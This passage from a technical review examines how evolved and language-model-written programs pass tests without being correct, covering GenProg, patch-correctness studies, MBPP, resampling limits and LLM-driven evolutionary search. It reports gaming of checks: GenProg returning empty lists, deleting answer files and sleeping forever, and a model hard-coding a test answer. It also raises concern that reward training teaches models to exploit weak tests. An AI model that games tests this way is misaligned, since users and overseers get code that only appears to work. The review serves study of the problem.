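Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024), in *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, therefore kept the loop but dropped the solver. Their system starts with ten random tests from an ordinary training set of 100 to 250. When a program passes them, the system runs it on the rest of the training set, adds one of the tests it fails and continues. The run ends when a program passes the whole training set.

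With an equal budget, this method did significantly worse than using the full set on four of 12 problems and better on only one. On some problems, many runs never found a program that passed the first ten tests, so they never received another. The researchers then made the system add a test that the best program so far failed whenever 50 generations went by without a new test. This version did significantly better than the full set on five problems and significantly worse on none. Successes rose from 38 to 62 out of 100 on Syllables, and from 61 to 89 on X-Word Lines.

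A program from this system has passed the same training set as one from an ordinary run, so the statistical evidence that it generalises is no stronger. Helmuth and colleagues report how many runs passed both the training set and the unseen tests, but not the generalisation rate, so some of the gain could have come from either more runs passing the training set or a higher rate of generalisation. Overall, the method was about as successful as random down-sampling, doing better on one problem and worse on two.

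### Effects, costs and requirements

| Change | Effect on generalisation | Cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled tests | Small Or Large: 2% with 25 tests, 48% with 200 | Working out each answer | Someone who knows the answers |
| Simplifying the finished program | 65% to 76% overall | About 3% of a run | A language in which shortened programs still run |
| A random quarter of the tests in each generation | 87% to 88% overall, but more programs pass | None for an equal budget | A full training set for the final check |
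| Metamorphic tests added to 200 labelled ones | Grade: 48% to 62%; Small Or Large: 48% to 62% | Two program runs per test | A relation that correct outputs must satisfy |
| Counterexamples from a solver | Proof for every input the specification covers | Usually under a second per check | A formal specification and a language the solver can handle |
| Counterexamples from the training set | Not reported separately; more successes on five of 12 problems | None for an equal budget | A full training set |

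The figures come from different GP systems and sets of problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Across them, though, using the same training tests more cleverly mainly increased the number of programs that passed. The clearest gains in the generalisation rate came from new information about what a correct program does (answers, relations or a specification) and from deleting code that the training tests had never constrained.

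Simplification is the easiest of these to add, because it needs no new tests and works on the finished program. The experiments with down-sampling and with counterexamples from the training set both included it. Even so, when all the training tests were used, only 32% of the passing programs for Small Or Large and 49% of those for Compare String Lengths generalised.

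## Program repair and code written by language models

Researchers built most of the tests in the earlier experiments to train and check evolved programs. Ordinary software comes with tests that programmers wrote to catch the mistakes programmers make. Code written by a machine can pass these tests in ways the programmers never considered.

### GenProg and its loopholes

Automated program repair starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. The others already pass and are included to stop a repair from breaking something else. GenProg, a well-known repair system based on genetic programming, counts any change as a repair if the changed program passes every test. Le Goues (2012) lists GenProg's three kinds of edit: deleting a statement, inserting a statement after another one, and replacing one statement with another. Versions that pass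 more tests are more likely to have offspring.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

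The program that returns an empty list passes the sorting test every time, because the test checks only that the output is in order. Even one such test is very hard to pass by chance, since a program that shuffled ten different numbers at random would put them in order about once in 3.6 million tries. Adding more tests of the same kind would make a lucky pass even less likely, but it would not catch the program that returns an empty list. To catch it, the tests would also have to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

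A search makes loopholes more dangerous because it keeps whatever scores well. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and to others in the population. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses almost no processor time.

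Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the stories do not show how often such things happen. Someone had to go through a whole set of repairs to find that out.

### Checking GenProg's repairs

GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. RSRepair, a related system that searches at random, had reportedly fixed all 24 bugs its developers tried, and AE, another related system, had fixed 54 of the 105. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches, or code changes, that these systems had produced.

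Many patches did not even give the right output on the original tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong, and had ignored what it printed. Qi and colleagues checked the outputs, then looked at whether the patches that still passed were correct:

| System | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
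|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Each system found a correct patch for only 11% to 20% of the bugs for which it could pass the tests. For each incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the error, so these verdicts do not rest on opinion alone.

Most of the passing patches removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Some patches deleted useful features, and some introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, the last system in the table, which can only remove functionality. It did at least as well as the other three systems, so their more elaborate searches gave no advantage on these bugs.

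In the experiment by Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, deleting code that was not needed to pass the training tests made evolved programs more general. The same kind of deletion damaged these open-source programs, probably because people had written the code, usually for a reason, and the tests covered only some of those reasons. Surplus code in an evolved program, by contrast, is left over from the search and has no purpose outside the tests.

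Qi and colleagues also strengthened the tests and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg then found no patches. One explanation is that its three types of edit could rarely produce a correct patch. A later system with a wider range of edits could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could do so for only three of those.

The other explanation is that the score gave the search no direction. For most of the bugs only one test failed, so the unrepaired program already passed all the others. A partly correct repair would usually score no better than the original, and an evolutionary search then does little more than try changes at random. The RSRepair paper had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg.

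### Passing patches far outnumber correct ones

Qi and colleagues could count only the patches that a system had returned. Long and Rinard (2016) wanted to know how many passing patches existed. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, they let two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, keep searching for up to 12 hours per bug and recorded every patch that passed. They used 69 of the 105 bugs, because the other 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to what the programs did.

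SPR and Prophet make the same kinds of edit. They can tighten or loosen the condition of an IF statement, put a condition around an existing statement, leave a function or loop early, or copy a statement and change a value in it. For 24 of the 69 bugs, at least one version of the systems could express a correct patch. Long and Rinard analysed php, the interpreter for a web programming language, separately because it had far more tests than the other programs. These are Prophet's results with its standard settings:

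| | php | Six other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per program | 8,471 | 12 to 773 |
| Bugs | 13 | 11 |
| Patches that passed every test | 285 | 2,564 |
| Correct patches among them | 18 | 7 |
| Share of passing patches that were correct | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Bugs for which the first patch to pass was correct | 10 | 5 |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference between the two columns to php's larger test suite. The bugs differ too, so the comparison is not controlled. But even with 8,471 tests, 94% of the php patches that passed were wrong.

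A patched program is the original with one small change, and the original already passed nearly all the tests. Passing them again shows mainly that the patch did not break anything the tests cover. Only the few tests that run the changed code, and whose results depend on it, give much evidence about the repair. A wrong patch can therefore pass a large number of tests, which would almost never happen if it had an independent chance of failing each one.

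The two systems differ in the order they try patches. SPR follows hand-written rules. Prophet learned from past repairs by human programmers which changes tend to be correct, and tries the most likely ones first. With the standard settings, a correct patch was available for 19 bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of them with SPR and for 15 with Prophet.

On the six smaller test suites, a random pick from all of Prophet's passing patches would have been correct about once in 366 tries. Yet for five of the nine bugs with any passing patch, the first one Prophet found was correct. All of these patches passed the tests, so the difference came from what Prophet had learned about human repairs rather than from the tests, as the earlier Bayes calculation implies.

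Giving the systems more options led them to find fewer correct patches. With the widest range of edits and ten times as many statements to consider, the search space contained correct patches for all 24 bugs, but the first patch that Prophet found was correct for only six, compared with 15 before. On some bugs the search ran out of time, and on others a wrong patch passed the tests before the search reached the correct one.

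These figures also leave out the 45 bugs for which neither system could express a correct patch, so any patch that passed the tests was wrong.

### What a language model adds

Prophet used human code only to rank its candidates. A language model uses what it learned from large amounts of human-written text, including code, to generate the candidates themselves. It usually also gets a description of the task in words.

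An early check of how such programs generalise used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, each with a description and three tests. In 2021 its creators had models with up to 137 billion parameters write 80 programs per problem. They then wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems. On 33 of the 50, at least one program passed the normal tests, and on 29, at least one also passed the harder ones.

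That is a success rate of 88%, but with only 33 problems the true rate could plausibly be between 73% and 95%. A problem also counted as solved if any program passed the harder tests, so a user who picked at random from the programs that passed the easier tests might do worse.

Three tests alone cannot explain why so many of the solutions were right. Even if every wrong program guessed yes or no at random, one in eight would pass all three. The more likely reason is that correct programs were already common among those the model wrote, which makes a pass much stronger evidence of correctness than it would be for a random program.

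A language model's wrong programs also differ from random ones. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. All the best model's solutions passed the three tests, but all those the researchers inspected removed every occurrence. The character never appeared more than twice in the tests, so removing every occurrence gave the right answer. More tests of this kind would not have exposed the mistake, but a single string containing the character three times would have.

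A person could easily have misread the task in the same way. A model that tends to write what people write will also tend to make the mistakes people make, and may make the same one repeatedly. The first few tests can be strong evidence because they eliminate programs that get the task completely wrong. Further tests of the same kind add much less than they would if the programs were guessing at random, since the remaining wrong programs may all share a mistake that those tests do not cover.

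Outright memorising was rare but did occur. For example, one problem asks whether a number is a Woodall number, one of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. The prompt included the three tests, in which 383 was the only Woodall number. The model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else.

### Sampling until a program passes

When a program fails its tests, a simple remedy is to keep asking the model for new ones until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how much this can achieve.

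For a single task, let c be the probability that the model writes a correct program, and f the probability that it writes a wrong one that passes. Assume that correct programs always pass. The attempts are independent, so however many failures come first, the chance that the first program to pass is correct is still P(correct) / P(pass), or

c / (c + f).

With c at 20% and f at 5%, this is 80%. Further attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they can't raise the accuracy above 80%. A model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate. The limit disappears only if f is zero, as it is with a proof checker.

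Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on MBPP and a similar benchmark, HumanEval, which both have extended versions with many more tests. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the extended ones.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues would not have seen the effect if they had used the original tests both to choose the programs and to measure accuracy.

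They also found that false passes became more common as the number of attempts grew. This seems odd, since c / (c + f) does not depend on the number of attempts. The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Imagine 80 easy tasks, with c at 50% and f at 1%, and 20 hard ones, with c at 0.1% and f at 1%:

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a wrong program that passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
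|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 78.6 | 3.5 | 4% |
| 100 | 79.6 | 13.7 | 15% |
| Unlimited | 80.2 | 19.8 | 20% |

Nearly all the easy tasks are finished within ten attempts. After that, almost all the programs that pass come from the hard tasks, where an attempt is ten times as likely to produce a wrong program that passes as a correct one. Going from 10 to 100 attempts therefore adds about one correct program and ten wrong ones.

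Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and tried several penalties for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show, even if the attempts were free. With high enough penalties, it was better not to use the model at all. For some models, false passes rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not say why.

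In a sample of ten false passes, most of the mistakes were ordinary. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another could not handle an empty list. Some programs were correct but too slow for the larger inputs in the extended tests. Tasks in both benchmarks are often unclear about what should happen in unusual cases, so a program can fail the extended tests by making a different but reasonable choice.

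GPT-4o and the other models in this study are now far behind the best ones. If the trend continued, stronger models would produce fewer false passes on the same tasks. But people also give them harder tasks, on which c is lower.

If developers train a model by rewarding it whenever its code passes the tests, it becomes more likely to write whatever passed, including programs that exploit a loophole. Resampling does not have this effect, because each attempt starts afresh. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on imperfect tests may learn to exploit the tests' weaknesses, though they did not study this.

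### Language models as mutation operators

Several recent systems use a language model in place of random mutation in an evolutionary search. The model reads a program and its results, then writes an altered version. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one such system, DIO-Agent, only examples of inputs and outputs, with no description of the task.

They use prime factorisation to show what is lost when a task is specified only by examples, without a description. The examples might include 4 → [2, 2], 12 → [2, 2, 3] and 30 → [2, 3, 5]. A program that only looks up these answers fits the examples but fails on 9. The description "compute the prime factors of n" would rule that program out.

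DIO-Agent has several defences against programs that pass the examples but don't generalise. It sorts the examples from easy to hard and reveals them in stages, starting each stage with the best program from the one before. It instructs the model to try simple changes first, such as a constant before a condition and a condition before a loop. The score also penalises programs that are long or that contain the examples themselves.

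On average across four groups of tasks, DIO-Agent solved 59%, compared with 47% for AlphaEvolve, an earlier system of this kind, and 32% for the language model without a search. DIO-Agent solved 51% without the stages and 54% without the preference for simple changes.

Even with these defences, many programs overfitted. Of 115 runs on tasks without images, 73 ended with a program that passed the held-out tests and 42 did not. In 36 of those 42, the program was right on every example in the last stage. Dong and colleagues count a task as solved only if the program also fits all the visible examples, so 109 programs fitted those examples and 73 of them (67%) generalised.

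The 36 overfitted programs averaged 834 characters, while the successful ones averaged 250. How a program's complexity changed from stage to stage was also informative:

| Change in complexity over the stages | Runs | Runs that passed the held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kept falling | 18 | 94% |
| Stayed the same | 37 | 84% |
| Rose, then fell | 18 | 67% |
| Kept rising | 34 | 26% |

Harder tasks need longer programs and are solved less often, which could produce this pattern by itself. Dong and colleagues therefore compared a larger set of runs with other methods' results on the same tasks. Programs that kept growing still succeeded 23 percentage points less often than expected from the difficulty of their tasks, and those that kept shrinking succeeded 21 points more often. A program would be expected to grow steadily if the search added a special case for each new example.

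The held-out tests in this study are a fairly weak check. The pass rates suggest that each task had eight visible examples and 15 held-out tests. A program with a 5% error rate would pass 15 random tests about 46% of the time, so the true generalisation rate may be lower than 67%.

But even 15 tests are enough to show that a language model searches very differently from an ordinary search. DIO-Agent solved four of seven parity tasks. Langdon and Poli's random programs without XOR did not come close to solving six-bit parity, and partial solutions do not guide an ordinary search towards a full one. In Python, parity takes only a short expression with the remainder operator, and a language model's training data probably contains many examples of it.

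*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) let the language model run its own experiments between official evaluations. One task was to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. The system scored each rule on 100 hidden sequences of items. The model had no access to these, but it had the range of item sizes and could generate any number of similar sequences. It needed no answer key, because it could score a rule by counting the bins used.

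The other task was to schedule jobs in a simulated factory. On both tasks, and with each of three language models, the system produced better programs on average than the same system without experiments. It also did better than OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The advantage held on the hidden instances, which had guided the search, and on new instances not used in the search.

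A run chose the best of 91 programs by their scores on the hidden instances, so new instances were needed to show that the gains did not come from that choice. The packing task used 100 more random sequences and 20 from a standard collection with the same range of sizes, and the scheduling task used new streams of jobs in the same five scenarios. The gains carried over to these new instances of the same kind, but have not been tested on other item sizes or busier factories.

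A candidate program runs inside the evaluator, so it could pass information about the hidden instances to the model by printing it. Peng and colleagues' system therefore withholds everything a candidate prints and returns only its scores and a brief account of any error.

### Predicting outside the tested range

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses hidden tests outside the conditions that the search could normally explore. A language model investigates a simulated system, such as two competing populations whose food supply it cannot observe. It runs experiments within a limited budget and writes a small program to model the system, and separate software fits the program's numerical constants to the data. The hidden tests start the system from more extreme conditions, intervene in it in new ways, or run it for much longer. A program passes if its average error on the hardest group of tests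 is less than a tenth of the system's variation, although a different rule applies to random systems.

Nine language models each investigated 80 systems, and 230 of the 720 final programs (32%) passed. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24 each. The models could submit a program that did not fit the training data exactly, so the 32% is not a generalisation rate in the earlier sense.

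The systems come from private random seeds, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training, though knowing how such equations usually look could still help them. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true one. This is possible because many programs can make nearly the same predictions.

In 268 of the 490 failures, the true equations passed the hidden tests once Ji and colleagues had fitted the equations' constants to data from the experiments the model had run. The data in those cases were good enough to complete the right program, so lack of data was not the main problem, although the data may not have been enough to distinguish the right program from every wrong one.

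The models tended to choose whichever program best fitted the existing data. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the last program predicted worse than an earlier one. In one case, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of two populations and reduced the training error by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. It had replaced a term that restrained one population's growth with one that let that population grow without limit above a threshold size. At the lowest food supply, the threshold was 0.97, and the population had not reached it in any of the experiments DeepSeek had run at that supply. One hidden test had more food, which put the threshold at 1.8, and started the population at 7.3.

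Such revisions seldom changed the final result. A model replaced a program that would have passed with one that failed in only seven of the 720 investigations. Far more often, it never found a program that would have passed.
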